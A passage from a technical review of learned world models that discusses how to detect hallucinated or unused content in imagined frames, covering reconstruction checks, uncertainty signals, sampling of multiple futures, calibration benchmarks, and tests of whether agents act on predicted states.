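|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | Encoder and decoder | Compare the reconstruction with the real frame | An unfamiliar maze appears with the wrong walls |
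| Action-marginalised | Predictor | Shuffle the actions and measure how much the prediction error rises | A plausible video that ignores the controls |
| Scene-diverging | Rollout over many steps | Compare the rollout with simply repeating the last real frame | The ball in Pong jumps back into play after a point |

In the three-row comparison, a perceptual failure appears as a difference between the real frame and the reconstruction. The other two failures are false predictions, which appear as differences between the reconstruction and the imagined frame.

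The maze shows why all three rows are needed. The reconstruction shows the agent and the goal in the right places but takes its walls from a training maze. The predictor then continues from this scene. Its imagined frames could match the reconstructions perfectly, and someone who saw only those two rows would conclude that the model represented the maze correctly. Comparing the reconstruction with the real frame reveals the wrong walls before the model has predicted anything.

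### Reconstruction on unseen tasks

Hansen and Wang measured reconstruction quality on 10 tasks from the training set and the 10 unseen ones. They also tested encoder–decoder pairs that other developers had trained on much larger collections of images or video:

| Encoder and decoder | PSNR on seen tasks | PSNR on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Wang's | 38.3 dB | 17.3 dB |
| The same, after further training that included the unseen tasks | 39.7 dB | 38.0 dB |
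| Wan 2.1 | 36.5 dB | 36.6 dB |
| Cosmos | 32.8 dB | 32.7 dB |

The fall from 38.3 to 17.3 decibels means the squared error grew about 125-fold. Wan 2.1 and Cosmos did equally well on both sets, so the unseen tasks are not inherently harder to reconstruct. The likely cause is that Hansen and Wang's training data did not cover such scenes.

The further training also shows why it matters which stage has failed. The researchers collected 50 episodes per task with random actions and retrained either the predictor alone or the whole model on them. They scored rollouts on the unseen tasks by how much their PSNR exceeded that of repeating the last real frame, so a negative score means the rollout was worse than a still image. The action ratio is the prediction error with shuffled actions divided by the error with the correct ones, so a higher ratio means the prediction depends more on the actions.

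| Further training | Reconstruction | Rollout compared with a still image | Action ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2 dB | −12.5 dB | 1.29 |
| Predictor only | 17.2 dB | −11.3 dB | 1.73 |
| Encoder, decoder and predictor | 35.8 dB | +2.7 dB | 2.00 |

Retraining the predictor alone barely improved the images. The ratio shows that the predictions became more responsive to the actions, but the poor reconstructions hid most of that progress. Someone judging the predictor by its decoded rollouts would have concluded that the extra data had hardly helped.

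### Warning signs without a real future frame

The three-row comparison works only after the event, when the real frame is available. Hansen and Wang propose three signals that a system can compute while it is running, without labels or extra training.

The residual comes from decoding a predicted state and encoding the resulting image again:

u_r = ‖ẑ − enc(D(ẑ))‖

A large residual means that re-encoding the decoded image does not recover the predicted state. Because this check directly tests whether the image matches the state, it also helps answer the mismatch objection.

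The residual can miss two kinds of error. A predicted state can be wrong for this scene but normal for another, such as one with the ball on the other side, and pass through decoding and re-encoding unchanged. The residual could also stay small in the maze if the encoder has replaced the unfamiliar walls with a complete layout from training, because the decoder can draw that layout and the encoder can map the image back to a similar state. In practice, the residual was still larger on unfamiliar scenes, averaging 3.86 on the unseen tasks and 1.33 on the seen ones after the adjustment for motion described below.

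The other two signals come from the way the predictor generates a state, by gradually removing noise:

- **Flow instability** measures how much the predictor's estimate of the finished state still changes in the later steps of this process.
- **Variation between seeds** measures how much the predicted states differ when the predictor starts from different random noise, with the same past and the same action.

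Fast-moving scenes raise all three signals even when the predictions are good. Hansen and Wang therefore divide each signal by the typical change in the latent state per step.

They compared the adjusted signals with rollout quality on about 9,000 recorded 24-frame sequences from the 200 training tasks. Higher signals accompanied worse rollouts, with a rank correlation of about 0.80 in magnitude for each signal. They also tested how well the signals identify tasks on which the model ignores actions or its rollouts are no better than a still image. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen failing task above a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing would score 0.5.

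| Signal | Actions ignored | Rollout no better than a still image |
|---|---|---|
| Residual, adjusted | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability, adjusted | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Variation between seeds, adjusted | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Amount of motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Number of training frames for the task | 0.596 | 0.534 |

The signals clearly predict failures, but motion alone identifies bad rollouts nearly as well, and slightly better than the residual does. The paper's statement that its signals consistently beat this baseline is therefore not quite right, although they do beat it at finding tasks where the model ignores actions. Motion may also account for part of the 0.80 correlation. When little moves, the rollout score tends to be low because repeating the last frame is hard to beat, and the adjusted signals are high because they are divided by a small amount of motion.

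Hansen and Wang also used the residual to decide which new data to collect. The world model imagined several possible trajectories, and the system carried out the one with the largest predicted residual, which led it towards situations where the model was likely to fail. They retrained the model on 50 such episodes per task and used it for planning in the unseen tasks:

| Source of the new episodes | Planning score (0 to 1) |
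|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Largest residual | 0.325 |
| Expert control | 0.362 |
| Human play | 0.362 |

Each score averages only three episodes per task, so small differences mean little, but the advantage over random data is consistent with the idea that the residual reveals gaps in the model's training data. Rebalancing the existing data also helped. The 20 tasks with the most footage supplied 26% of the frames and the 20 with the least supplied 0.7%. Sampling all tasks equally improved rollouts by an average of 0.88 decibels.

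Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination in world models is mainly a problem of data coverage. Their reconstruction results support this well for unfamiliar scenes. The conclusion is less convincing as a general explanation, because Strohm and colleagues' encoder failed to preserve the pusher even in the task it was trained on, and an additional training loss recovered it. Hansen and Wang also tested only simulated tasks and one moderately sized model. They leave open whether the results hold for real robots, whose cameras add noise and often miss part of the scene.

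## One video out of many possible futures

No model can predict from a single image which way a ball will leave a symmetric fork. If a model's predictor has a random component, as diffusion predictors and the Dreamer agents do, two runs from the same frame with the same actions can produce different rollouts. The imagined frames a viewer sees may come from one of these rollouts, an average over them, or a few that somebody selected.

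### Samples, averages and selected futures

Suppose that a model sends the ball left in 70% of its rollouts and right in 30%.

| Display | What the viewer sees | What the display hides |
|---|---|---|
| One random sample | A sharp ball on one side | The other possible outcome |
| Average of many decoded rollouts | Two faint balls, the left one darker | What any single future looks like |
| One example of each outcome | Two sharp videos side by side | That the model produces one of them more than twice as often |

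*Stochastic Variational Video Prediction* (2017) showed the difference between a sample and an average using clips of a shape that moves in one of eight random directions. A deterministic model trained on squared error predicted the average of all outcomes, while a model with a random component predicted a different future each time it was sampled. Denton and Fergus (2018), in *Stochastic Video Generation with a Learned Prior*, used handwritten digits that bounce off the edge of the frame at a random speed and angle. A deterministic model's frames were sharp until a digit hit the edge, then blurred. Samples from their model stayed sharp and showed different bounces, and the distribution of bounces closely matched the true one.

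To compute their scores, however, Denton and Fergus drew 100 futures per test clip and kept the one closest to the real recording. A model that gives the true outcome only a 5% chance will produce it at least once in 99.4% of such sets, so a model can score well mostly by producing a wide range of futures. They used the same method to choose some of the images they show of people moving. This selection requires knowing what happened, so nobody can use it for events that haven't happened yet.

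The same averaging can happen before decoding, in a deterministic predictor trained on squared error between latent states, such as LeWorldModel's. Suppose one number in the latent state stores the ball's position, with −1 for left and 1 for right. If both are equally likely, the average is 0, and the decoder may draw a sharp ball in the middle, where it can never go. In a real model, which may spread the position over many numbers, the average state could also decode to a smear or a malformed ball.

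*Decoupled Drift-Diffusion World Models for Consistent Future Frame Prediction* (Arapin, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compares an average prediction with a sampled one from the same model. The model, D3WM, predicts an average next latent state, then uses diffusion to sample a sharp one. The paper tests both on BridgeData V2, which contains recordings of a robot arm handling objects on a table.

| Test | Average | Sample |
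|---|---|---|
| PSNR, four steps ahead (higher is better) | 22.8 dB | 21.9 dB |
| Difference between a robot policy's paths from the predicted and the real frame (lower is better) | 1.45 | 1.06 |
| Error of the action chosen from 32 candidates (lower is better) | 0.038 | 0.022 |

The averaged prediction was closer to the real frame by PSNR but less useful for control. In the test with 32 candidates, it gave an error of 0.038, the same as choosing at random. Arapin and colleagues explain that an averaged prediction resembles the outcome of every candidate, so it cannot separate good candidates from bad ones.

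D3WM also predicts each future frame from the starting image separately from the other frames, so nothing keeps the frames consistent. A strip of its samples could show the ball on the left in one frame and on the right in the next, even though each frame is a plausible future by itself.

### Variation from the predictor and from the decoder

With a generative decoder, two videos can differ because the predicted states differ or because the decoder filled in the same state differently. Let x be the brightness of one pixel in the imagined frame and ẑ the predicted latent state. The total variance of x over many videos is

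Var(x) = E[Var(x | ẑ)] + Var(E[x | ẑ])

E[Var(x | ẑ)] is the average variance among images decoded from the same latent state, and this variance comes from the decoder. Var(E[x | ẑ]) measures how much the average decoded image varies across predicted latent states.

Now let the ball appear on the left in half of the videos, and take a pixel that is 1 if the ball is on the left and 0 if it is not. Its total variance is 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25, which can arise in quite different ways:

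| What the latent state contains | Variance within one state | Variance between states | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The side the ball takes | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Nothing about the side | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A hint, so that the decoder draws the ball on the left 90% of the time from half of the states and 10% from the rest | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

All three models produce the same mix of videos. If the latent state contains the side, every video shows a prediction of the world model. If it contains nothing about the side, the ball's position is invented detail. Someone who has access to the model can tell these cases apart with two experiments:

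1. Fix one predicted state and decode it many times with new noise, as in the repeated-sampling test described earlier. The variance of these images, averaged over many predicted states, is the variance within a state.
2. Fix the decoder's noise and rerun the predictor. Any difference between the images must then come from the latent states.

The variance in the experiment with fixed noise can differ from the variance between states. In the example with the hint, suppose the decoder draws a random number from 0 to 1 and puts the ball on the left if the number is below 0.9 for some states and below 0.1 for the others. If the fixed number lies between 0.1 and 0.9, the side depends only on the state, and the variance is 0.25. Otherwise the ball is always on the same side, and the variance is 0. The average over all fixed numbers is 0.8 · 0.25 = 0.20. Subtracting the variance within a state from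 the total gives 0.16, the variance between states.

A deterministic decoder adds no variance of its own, so rerunning the predictor is enough. But identical videos do not mean the outcome is certain. If the latent state does not encode which side the ball is on, a decoder trained on squared error draws the same two grey balls every time, and the total variance is zero.

### Valdi's four least similar futures

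In the racing game that Valdi plays, the track ahead is hidden, so the same frame and list of actions can lead to many different futures. To show that their diffusion predictor can produce several of these, Lindenberg and Chitta generated 100 imagined futures from one starting state and decoded the final state of each. They then measured the visual similarity of every pair of final images and displayed the four futures that were least alike.

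The model produced at least four visibly different continuations, which is good evidence that it can predict a range of futures. The decoder appears to be deterministic, so the differences come from the predicted states. Some of the visible difference could still be decoder error, since a badly decoded state also looks unlike the others and so is more likely to be selected.

The display doesn't show how likely each future is. Suppose that 97 of the 100 futures show a left-hand bend, one shows a right-hand bend, one a straight road and one a hairpin. The four least similar futures would probably be one of each kind, as they would if each kind had appeared 25 times. A continuation with a probability of 1% has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 draws, and if it does appear, choosing the least similar futures makes it more likely to be displayed.

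The displayed futures also vary more than those the planner normally uses. Lindenberg and Chitta generated them with eight diffusion steps, while the planner uses one by default. With one step, the model typically produces a single continuation of the track. More steps increased the variety and slightly lowered the driving scores, but the drop was within the variation between training runs.

Earlier work shows a few distinct futures without reporting how often the model produces each one. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023) presents two eight-second futures from MILE, a driving model. In one, the car drives through a green light, and in the other it stops because the imagined light turns red. Showing one example of each gives no reason to think the two are equally likely, though a reader might assume so.

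### How often each future appears

A viewer can estimate how likely an outcome is under the model by counting how often it appears in random samples, but small sets give unreliable estimates. If the ball goes left in half of the model's futures and right in the other half, four random videos will all show the same side one time in eight. Even with 32 videos, the observed share has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

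Even an exact count gives only the model's own frequencies, which may be wrong. *CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) tested six video generators on nine scenes with known odds, including a ball at a symmetric fork, with 32 videos per scene from each model. For most combinations of model and scene, the outcomes differed significantly from the true odds. In the most extreme case, Google's Veo 3.1 produced the same dice result every time. Each video can look plausible by itself, so finding the fault requires counting outcomes across many videos.

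*PAWBench* (Pu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) measured range and likelihood separately for eleven video generators, with 50 videos per scene. It scored likelihood error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's percentages and the true ones, so a 70/30 split scores 20 when the truth is 50/50. The generators averaged 31.2. In simulations of perfectly calibrated models with the same numbers of videos, the average error stayed below 9.22 in 99% of runs, so chance does not explain the generators' error.

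Generating twice as many videos produced additional outcomes for three of the four models tested, but the frequencies of the outcomes were hardly more accurate. Pu and colleagues also tried starting noises chosen to be unlike one another. For NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Super, this raised the share of possible outcomes that appeared from 55% to 64%, but the error in the frequencies fell only from 20.5 to 19.4. They conclude that the method samples more of the outcomes the model can already produce without changing the distribution it has learned.

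The odds of each possible future in real traffic are unknown, because each situation happens only once. *DriveOddsBench* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by pooling 200 recordings. Eleven video models each generated 16 futures per recording, and the researchers measured quantities such as the gap to the car ahead. Before measuring the real future, they passed it through each model's own encoder and decoder, so that it had the same decoding errors as the generated ones. If a model's samples follow the real odds, the real value is equally likely to take any rank among the 17, and it falls outside the samples' range with probability 2/17, or 11.8%. The measured rates ranged from 28% to 61%, so even someone who watched every sample would often not have seen what really happened. In one case the car ahead braked, but it did not brake in any of the 16 futures from Orbis 2, the model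 with the lowest rate.

All these models output video, so the results may not carry over to latent predictors such as Valdi's.

### Marking uncertain regions on the frame

A viewer rarely has time to watch 16 videos. An alternative is to show one and colour the parts that may be wrong. Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, do this for video models that predict the results of a robot's actions. Their method, C³, works as follows:

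1. A probe reads the internal features of the video model while it generates a latent video.
2. For each element of the latent video, the probe estimates the probability q that the element lies within a chosen distance of its true value.
3. In training, y is 1 if the element really was that close and 0 if it was not, and one version of the probe minimises (q − y)². If an element is accurate with probability p, the expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest at q = p. Overstating or understating the confidence therefore costs more than reporting it correctly.
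4. To draw the map, the researchers encode plain red, green and blue frames, mix the resulting latent states according to q, and decode the mixture. They lay the result over the imagined frame, with red for uncertain regions.

In one example, a green object appears from nowhere in the robot's gripper, and the map colours it red. In another, the map marks the area hidden behind the robot's arm.

Mei and colleagues report the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of elements that were accurate. It was 0.073 on DROID, or about 7 percentage points, and 0.100 on 50 new recordings with unfamiliar objects, lighting, backgrounds or gripper attachments.

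A map can be perfectly calibrated and still not locate any errors. For example, it could give 90% everywhere when 90% of all elements are accurate. The correlation between confidence and error is a better measure of how well a map locates errors, and its ideal value is −1. It was −0.37 for a version of the probe with one fixed error threshold and −0.17 for a version with an adjustable one. On DROID, the adjustable version's correlation was −0.15. The maps therefore locate errors only weakly, despite the striking examples. Measuring how much repeated generations differ, much like Hansen and Wang's variation between seeds, gave a slightly stronger correlation in a direct comparison (0.42 against 0.36 in magnitude). However, this method requires generating several videos.

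The theoretical guarantee of calibration holds only for situations like those in the training data. Over long videos, the map can fail to preserve earlier uncertainty about a region. The probe is underconfident when the permitted distance is very small. Calibration error rose to 0.33 when the researchers used diffusion forcing, a technique that gives different frames different amounts of noise.

C³ also checks latent states, not pixels, so if the predicted state is accurate, the map probably won't mark detail that the decoder invents.

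D3WM produces a similar map with a different method. For each location in the latent grid, it predicts an average μ and a variance σ², and its training minimises

L = ½ · Σ [ log σ² + (z − μ)² / σ² ]

where z is the true latent value. For a given average, the best σ² is the expected squared error at that location. The map also controls the generation of the image. Where the variance is low, the result stays close to the average, and where it is high, the diffusion model fills in new content. Arapin and colleagues show the map beside frames from a moving camera, where it highlights areas that were hidden in the original view. In this case the map tells the viewer which parts of the scene the model had to make up.

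Neither kind of map shows how the outcomes in different uncertain regions depend on each other. For the ball at the fork, an ideal map would mark both exits, but it would look the same if there were two balls, each of which might or might not appear.

### What an honest display would state

Liu and colleagues' captions are a good example to follow. In one, they state that the case "was chosen to show the failure". In another, they explain that a rule selected the case as typical because the number of models that missed the real outcome was the median over comparable cases. They also give the number of samples (16), the length of the real video before the prediction (two seconds) and the length of the generated future (six seconds). They did not discard or redraw any samples.

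Any display of an imagined future should state the number of samples, the rule for selecting them, the horizon, and whether the model received real frames along the way. A strip of 50 imagined frames may be one rollout of 50 steps, or ten rollouts of five steps that each start from a new real image. The two strips have the same format, but the restarts remove the accumulated error every five steps.

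Valdi's four futures are the least similar of 100. Each covers five model steps (15 steps of the game) from one real frame, with no later observations. The model used eight diffusion steps to generate them, while the planner normally uses one. A full caption would include these facts. It could also give the number of the 100 futures that resembled each of the four, so that viewers would know how often the model produced futures like them.

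## Whether the system uses what the picture shows

A decoded image can match the latent state perfectly and still show something that has no effect on what the system does. Suppose an imagined frame shows a glass near the edge of a table. The latent state may contain the glass's position, but the robot's policy may not use it.

### Recoverable, represented and used

Three claims about a fact, such as the position of that glass, are easy to confuse:

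- Recoverable: some network, however large, can compute the fact from the latent state.
- Represented: the latent state holds the fact in a form that the model's own parts, such as the predictor or the policy, can read.
- Used: the fact affects what the system does, so changing it in the latent state can change the action.

A decoder or probe can do calculations of its own, so it can recover a fact that the model doesn't represent. For example, a latent state that lists the piece on every square of a chessboard contains enough information to work out who is winning, but the model may never have worked it out. Similarly, a decoder trained on predicted states can draw a block in the right place even when the predictor put it in the wrong place.

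A fact can also be represented without being used. Suppose a latent state stores a ball's position p twice, as z = (p, p). The policy moves left when the first copy is negative, and the decoder draws the ball from the second. The picture and the action agree in every ordinary situation, but the second copy has no influence on the action, so changing it alone would move the ball in the picture and leave the action as it was.

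LeWorldModel's planner ranks plans by squared distance from the goal over all 192 numbers in the latent state, but even a number included in that distance can have no effect on the ranking. Suppose one of them stores the brightness b of a lamp that the robot cannot affect, and b_g is the lamp's brightness in the goal image. That number adds the same amount, (b − b_g)², to the squared distance for every plan, so the ranking would be the same without it.

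### From the picture to the action

People who look at imagined frames often reason as follows:

1. The imagined frame shows X.
2. The decoder read X from the latent state.
3. The latent state drives the agent's actions.
4. Therefore the agent expects X and acts on it.

Premise 2 is false if X is an invented detail. Premise 3 may be true of the latent state as a whole, but some facts in the state may still not affect the action, as in the lamp example. In some systems premise 3 is false because the agent chooses its actions without using the predicted states that the viewer sees.

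The conclusion can be false even if all the premises are true, because a planner also generates futures that it then rejects. LeWorldModel's planner discards most of the action sequences it tries, and a frame in which the arm knocks over the glass may come from one of these. Such a frame shows what the model predicts would happen if the robot took those actions, not what the robot will do.

### Hidden states in the Game of Life

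For most networks, nobody knows what a hidden state (the vector a network computes on the way to its output) should contain. In *Visualizing Neural Network Imagination*, Wichers, Tao and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells in which fixed rules determine each board from the one before. They trained a recurrent network to take the first board and output a later one, such as the fourth, without using the boards in between as training targets. They then fed the network's intermediate hidden states into the decoder that normally draws the final board, and compared the images with the true boards in between.

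Let s₁ to s_m be the true boards and h₁ to h_n the images decoded from the intermediate hidden states, with every pixel rounded to 0 or 1. Then

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ f(hᵢ, sⱼ) / min(n, m − 2)

where j runs from 2 to m − 1, which leaves out the boards used in training. The function f is 1 if at least 95% of the pixels agree, 0.5 if another image has already matched the same board, and 0 otherwise. With four boards and two hidden states, two images that match different boards score 2/2 = 1. If both match the same board, they score 1.5/2 = 0.75.

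| Steps in the game and in the network | Also trained to rebuild the starting board | Same weights at every step | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | Yes | 1.00 |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | 0.99 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | 0.93 |
| 3 | No | Yes | 0.56 |
| 3 | Yes | No | 0.40 |

These averages cover only networks that predicted the final board with 99% accuracy, and each run's score comes from the better of two decoders. Wichers and colleagues trained the alternative decoder, with the rest of the network frozen, to produce images that another network could not tell from real boards. In networks that had to cover three steps of the game in two steps of their own, this raised the average score from 0.15 to 0.71. The hidden states had not changed, so they must already have contained much of the information that the original decoder failed to show.

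Neither decoder was trained on the correct intermediate boards. This strengthens the study, because a decoder trained on those boards could have learned to calculate them from a stored copy of the starting board.

The networks also learned the boards in order. In 15 networks with three steps, accuracy on the second board reached 98% about 5,500 training steps before accuracy on the fourth did, and the third board reached it about 2,800 steps before the fourth. Wichers and colleagues think this is because the network needs the intermediate boards to predict the final one. The learning order is good evidence that the networks represent the intermediate boards, and fair evidence that they use them. Flipping one cell in a hidden state would be a stronger test, since the rules determine exactly how the final board should change.

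The method did not work when they tried it on a larger network trained on chess.

### What MuZero's latent states contain

MuZero is a harder case, because nothing in its standard training encourages latent states that a decoder could turn into pictures. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced the system, defines it by three functions, written here in the notation used above:

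z⁰ = enc(o₁, …, oₜ)

(rᵏ, zᵏ) = pred(zᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

(pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(zᵏ)

Here k counts imagined steps, r is the predicted reward, p gives the probability of each next action, and v is the value, an estimate of the total reward still to come. Training compares only r, p and v with their targets.

De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, examined agents trained on MountainCar, a task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The latent state had only four numbers, so they could plot it almost completely. It largely preserved the car's position and velocity, although neither was a training target. But the layout had changed so that situations the car could quickly reach from one another lay close together.

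They then followed one sequence of actions in two ways, by encoding each real observation and by encoding only the first one and predicting the rest. The two paths ran through different regions of the latent space. This kind of mismatch makes a post-hoc decoder's images hard to trust.

The agents nevertheless all solved the task when de Vries and colleagues let them see the real situation only once every ten steps and act on predicted states in between. One agent, trained with a penalty on the distance between predicted and encoded states, solved it with up to 200 steps between observations, though this result comes from a single run. A penalty of this kind and another that required a decoder to recover the true observation from the predicted state both sped up learning on MountainCar, but neither helped on CartPole, a pole-balancing task.

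He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured how well the model predicts rewards, which is what its training is for. For a given sequence of h actions, the error is

| Σₖ γᵏ rₜ₊ₖ − Σₖ γᵏ r̂ₜ₊ₖ |

where k runs from 0 to h − 1, r̂ is the predicted reward, and γ, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. On CartPole, Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout, the error was close to zero over short horizons and grew over longer ones. It was also larger for sequences that the agent was unlikely to choose.

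MuZero normally searches a tree of possible actions, guided by its policy. He et al. instead gave all actions equal weight and estimated values with random rollouts in the model. The search then failed completely on Lunar Lander and Breakout and worked only partly on CartPole. They conclude that the policy keeps the search among actions for which the model is accurate. An imagined future from a rarely visited branch is therefore likely to be less accurate, and it also has less influence on the chosen action.

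Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained MuZero together with a decoder on Go, Gomoku and three Atari games. In Breakout, the decoded images left out the ball, even for states encoded from real frames. The agent still averaged 359 points, close to the 383 of a version without a decoder. It could hardly have scored so well without information about the ball's position, so its latent state almost certainly contains that information. The decoder probably leaves out the ball because, as in the missing-ball calculation, omitting so few pixels adds very little to its loss. An object's absence from the picture is therefore weak evidence that the agent ignores it.

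In Gomoku, MuZero's search often continues past the end of the game or places a stone on an occupied square. The decoded boards for these impossible positions are blurry, but the values remain accurate for about ten steps after the game ends. In Go, the mean value over a series of predicted states was more accurate than a single prediction far ahead, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled. Averaging helps only up to a point, and in Breakout and *Ms. Pac-Man* the agents played worse when the search grew to thousands of simulations.

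### Removing image reconstruction from training

*Dreamer-CDP* removes the reconstruction loss from the third Dreamer, which is another way to test whether the system needs it. The world model instead learns to predict the encoder's summary of the next image, and the loss is the negative cosine similarity between the predicted and actual summaries.

| Agent | Crafter score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
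| Third Dreamer, with reconstruction | 14.5% ± 1.6 | 11.7 ± 1.9 |
| Dreamer-CDP | 16.2% ± 2.1 | 9.8 ± 0.4 |
| MuDreamer, an earlier agent without reconstruction | 7.3% ± 2.6 | 5.6 ± 1.6 |
| Dreamer-CDP without the new loss | 3.2% ± 1.2 | Not given |

The Crafter score gives extra weight to rare achievements. The two best agents score about the same, with a difference within the variation between runs, but the Dreamer with reconstruction collects more reward. Its results come from earlier publications, not from a new side-by-side test.

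The experiment shows that an agent can play Crafter about as well when nothing in its training requires its latent states to be decodable into images. This is consistent with DINO-WM's lower success rate when the decoder's loss also trained its predictor. The experiment does not show that the Dreamer trained with reconstruction does not use the objects in its pictures, since an agent trained either way needs information about where the trees and enemies are.

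### Removing the imagined future at run time

World-action models are robot controllers built on pretrained video generators. Some first generate the future as a sequence of compressed frames, then compute actions to match it. In these systems the actions depend on the predicted frames, so premise 3 is at least partly true.

Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, asked whether the robot needs this future when it acts, or whether the benefit comes from learning to predict video in training. Their controller, Fast-WAM, learns to predict video but chooses actions from the current image alone. They compared it with three variants on LIBERO and on RoboTwin, a set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots:

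| Version | Success on RoboTwin | Success on LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM: video training, no future at run time | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Video and actions generated together | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Video generated first, then actions | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| No video training and no future at run time | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Removing the imagined future made little difference to the averages, but removing the video training lowered both. Without video training, a real robot folding towels succeeded only 10% of the time. Fast-WAM took 190 milliseconds to compute its actions, compared with 810 for the version that generates the video first.

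The averages do not show how much the results vary between tasks. In the standard RoboTwin scenes, Fast-WAM pressed a stapler in 90% of trials, compared with 52% and 50% for the versions that imagine a future. It was worse at moving a stapler onto a pad, succeeding in 77% of trials compared with 85% and 89%. Imagining the future may therefore change what the robot does, sometimes for the worse, although some of the differences could come from training each version separately.

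Premise 3 clearly fails for Fast-WAM. Its action network, by design, cannot read future frames, even in training. An engineer could still have the video network generate a future from the current image and show it to an operator. That video might be realistic and even correct, but the robot would have chosen the same action without it.

Kapoor, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *iWAM*, reached a different result in November by testing on unfamiliar tasks and scenes. They trained controllers on DROID and tested each on three simulated and three real tasks:

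| Version | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Actions from the current image only, as in Fast-WAM | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| Video generated first, then actions | 96.7% | 80.0% |
| iWAM | 91.7% | 85.0% |

Without the imagined future, the robot sometimes handled objects unrelated to the instruction. Asked to put three blocks in a bowl, it placed at least one in 80% of trials but never all three. On LIBERO tasks, which resemble the training data, the same two designs were only about one percentage point apart. The two papers therefore agree about familiar tasks, and the imagined future seems to matter most in new situations.

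The iWAM results also show that the robot does not need a finished picture. A video generator of this type turns random noise into a future in many small steps, and the same noise always leads to the same future. Kapoor and colleagues trained a network to approximate this path in one step, in either direction. In training, they work backwards from the recorded future to its noise, then give the policy the features the network computes from that noise. At run time, the controller draws new noise and runs the network once. The resulting features contain information about one specific future, but the controller never generates a finished frame of it.

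Even for the version that generates the whole video, these results show only that the action depends on some information about the future. They do not show which details affect the action, and the colour of the tablecloth, for example, may make no difference.

Removing the imagined future also removes some computation, so experiments need to control for that. *See What I Need, Dream What I Want* (2026) reports that a robot using its navigation policy collided in 18.05% of episodes when it imagined nothing. Adding latent states with no training target lowered the rate to 15.90%, so some of the benefit of imagining a future may come from the extra computation rather than the prediction. The paper also reports on decoders trained to read depth and the layout of objects from a latent state predicted 0.4 seconds ahead. They were more accurate than decoders that used summary features of the real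 future image, which shows that this information can be recovered from the predicted state.

### Editing the latent state

The most direct way to test whether the system uses a fact is to change that fact in the latent state and see what the system does. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes, for the predictor, information that someone can decode from a state that changes the rest of the rollout when edited.

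To test whether a robot uses the position of an obstacle shown in its imagined frames, one could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a situation in which the obstacle's position should change the best action, for example by making the robot pass on the other side.
2. Encode two images, o and o′, that differ only in the position of the obstacle, and add the difference to the state under study: z′ = z + enc(o′) − enc(o).
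3. Decode z and z′, and check that the obstacle has moved and the rest of the image has not.
4. Run the policy or the planner from both states and compare the actions.
5. Repeat this with random edits of the same size, since any large disturbance might change the action.

If a linear probe estimates the position as w · z + b, an alternative to step 2 is to set z′ = z + d · w / ‖w‖², the smallest edit that shifts the estimate by d.

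| Image after the edit | Action after the edit | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| The obstacle moves | Changes to suit the new position | The system uses the position |
| The obstacle moves | Stays the same | The system does not use the information that the decoder reads |
| No change | Changes to suit the new position | The system uses the position, but the decoder does not show it |
| No change | Stays the same | The edit probably missed the position |

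An unchanged action is weaker evidence than a changed one, because the state may hold a second copy of the position that the edit did not change. An edit can also produce a state unlike any that the encoder outputs, in which case neither the picture nor the action is very informative. In real scenes, an edit meant to move the obstacle may also change something the decoder does not draw, such as the predicted risk of a collision.

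LeWorldModel's surprise test does not replace such an edit, since it measures a prediction error and not a choice of action.

*CausalDreamer* (2026) builds the separation into the model by dividing the latent state into four groups, according to whether the agent can control their contents and whether they matter for reward. It predicts reward from only the reward-relevant groups. When only the background of a scene changes, most of the change appears in the other groups, where it cannot alter the reward predicted from that state, however prominent it is in a picture. The model planned better than its unmodified version on familiar tasks and altered variants of them, but in new environments neither did meaningfully better than random actions.

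### Control tasks for probes

Probes are a common alternative to decoded images, but an accurate probe may have done most of the work itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for language models. Suppose a probe reads a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the model's vectors. In the control task, every distinct word receives a random part of speech, and the same kind of probe has to learn these random labels. Then

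selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control has a selectivity of only 5 points. It can memorise almost any labelling, so its accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about the model. If the scores are 93% and 40%, the selectivity is 53 points and the evidence is much stronger. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy on parts of speech.

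For a world model, one could divide the table in a robot's scene into small squares, give each square a random label, and train a probe to predict the label of the square under the cup. A large image decoder deserves the same suspicion as a large probe.

The control has a weakness too, because the model can help a probe learn even random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) presents a probe that scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can account for success on random labels. In the example with the table, a latent state that stores the cup's exact position makes the random labels easier to learn, so a high control score does not mean that the probe succeeded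 without the model's help.

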